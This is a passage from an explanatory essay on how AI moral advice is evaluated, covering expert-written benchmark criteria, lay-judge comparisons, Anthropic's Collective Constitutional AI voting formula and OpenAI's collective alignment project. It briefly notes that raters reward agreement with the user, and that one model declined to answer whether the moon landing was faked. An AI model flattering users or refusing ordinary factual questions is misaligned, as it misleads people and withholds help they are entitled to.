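Eleven experts wrote essays on 30 of the dilemmas to test whether the criteria favoured one side. Good essays for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference easily explained by chance. But the researchers had assigned the conclusions in the first set of essays at random. If each expert's criteria favoured that expert's own conclusion, the bias would raise the first set's scores in some dilemmas and the second set's in others, and the averages would still be equal. A better check would compare the two essays' scores within each dilemma.

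The experts' good essays also fell well short of full marks, so a model's low score doesn't prove that it reasons worse than a philosopher. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates models. They asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72%.

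This shows that the models can produce most of the considerations that philosophers raise. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, because a small model with 3 billion parameters covered 81%. A long list of sensible points may be enough to score highly on this measure. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that listing points is a different task from organising them into a sound argument.

They also used one model to rewrite criteria that seemed too specific and another to review the changes. This altered 44% of the experts' criteria and raised the average score from 71% to 89%. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. But a more general criterion is easier to satisfy, and here models determined which of the experts' demands were excessive.

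The experts' and models' points also differed somewhat. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, points unique to the models outnumbered points unique to the experts by more than two to one. Most of that difference came from points about framing and practical advice. The experts more often raised specific consequences, such as effects on careers and institutions. A developer could reasonably use experts to find considerations missing from a model's answers, though this wouldn't establish which consideration should matter most.

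### When lay people judge the advice

Several studies have asked lay people to judge moral advice from models and from humans. In a modified Turing test by Aharoni and colleagues (2024), people rated a model's moral judgments at least as highly as other people's. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a model with a professional ethicist and, according to Zhu and Lazar's summary, found that the model can rival the ethicist in "perceived moral expertise". The word "perceived" matters because a high rating can reflect good advice, good writing or both.

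In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) ran two larger comparisons that show how much the set-up affects the results. In each, about 590 people on Prolific saw pairs of answers to a moral problem and said which was better in five respects, such as spotting what mattered and reaching a clear conclusion.

On 12 problems from published datasets, none of the six models did worse than lay people on any of the five measures, and GPT-4o did better on four. The researchers then wrote 12 new problems that avoided morally loaded words and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three models did significantly worse than lay people at spotting what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its result implies that its answer would beat a lay person's in about 41% of direct comparisons. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date,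 but a problem that uses morally loaded words and leaves out irrelevant facts still gives a model part of the answer.

In the second experiment, people also judged answers by professional philosophers and rated them no better or worse than the lay answers. This doesn't show that an average crowdworker reasons as well as a philosopher, because Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of four to six lay answers to each problem and the best of three from philosophers. The judges were also lay people, who may have missed strengths that a philosopher would recognise.

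The judges didn't agree with each other very much either. On average, about 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair. Each pair had eight to twelve judges, and with that many, random clicking would produce about 61 to 64%.

Kilov and colleagues say that differences in style may have influenced the results. They suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or the reverse, so that both sound alike. This would show whether the models' lead came from style or content, but a preference for the content wouldn't prove that it was right. Anthropic's raters favoured agreement with the user as well as truth, so a daughter who wants permission to lie may rate answer A highly for giving it.

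Such ratings are still useful to a developer because they show which advice people find clear and are likely to trust. That trust is also a reason for caution, since wrong advice can do more damage when it sounds wise.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can ask the public what rules a chatbot should follow instead of hiring people to rate its answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this. They used Anthropic's existing method of training a model on written principles, but the public supplied the principles.

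The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

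Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group *g* that agreed with it:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.48. If 90% and 85% agree, the score is 0.77. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the first statement would fail, however large the group with 95% agreement was. This formula gives a dissenting group more protection than a simple vote would, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on AI and legal theory, calls the process a kind of rule by the majority.

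Anthropic trained one model on principles chosen by the public and an otherwise identical model on the company's own principles. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public put more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of the BBQ test, and the two did equally well at mathematics and language. Raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

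The researchers still chose the voting system, the cut-off and the final wording. They set the cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Participants also had no say over whether Anthropic would use their rules in a product.

A bigger problem for ethics tasks is that the procedure selects rules nearly everyone likes. People can agree that a chatbot should be truthful and kind, but the daughter needs to know what to do when she can't be both. Huang and colleagues concede that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

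For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed between five and 20 prompts each. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They ranked four answers to every prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion, since OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts.

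A researcher and a reasoning model each turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that a participant looking at one prompt might not think of, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

Both projects consulted a broader public than the early chatbot developers did, and OpenAI's project led the company to change its rules. But neither gave participants a binding vote. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence about public opinion, and the companies decided what to do with it.

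### Lay people, philosophers or the company

Lay people have the strongest claim to be consulted when a decision affects them and expertise can't settle it. The daughter and her mother will live with the results of the advice, and people like them may know things about dementia that no philosopher has thought of. Moral philosophers are also as likely as other academics to be swayed by the order in which they see cases. But these points support asking carers and people with dementia, and an ordinary pool of crowdworkers may include neither. A majority of the people affected could also be wrong.

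Experts can be more useful before anyone votes. A clinician can correct a false belief about what the mother will remember, and a philosopher can point out that the daughter might change the subject without lying. But these skills don't show that experts are better at choosing between honesty and kindness, because there is no answer key to test that against. The *MoReBench* experts also weren't a neutral panel, since nearly three quarters were men and more than half came from the United States.

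A developer's written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts a clear set of principles with the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind RLHF, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents its rules as something the public can criticise and help improve. Written rules also show who is responsible. A company can't blame its raters if its chatbot recommends a cruel lie because the rules allow it.

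Coyne, however, warns that leaving moral decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. Publishing the rules lets people object, but the company can ignore their objections. Rules also have to be specific to be of much use. A rule stating when a chatbot may recommend telling a confused person a comforting lie would give the public something definite to argue about, and raters could then report cases where it leads to bad advice.
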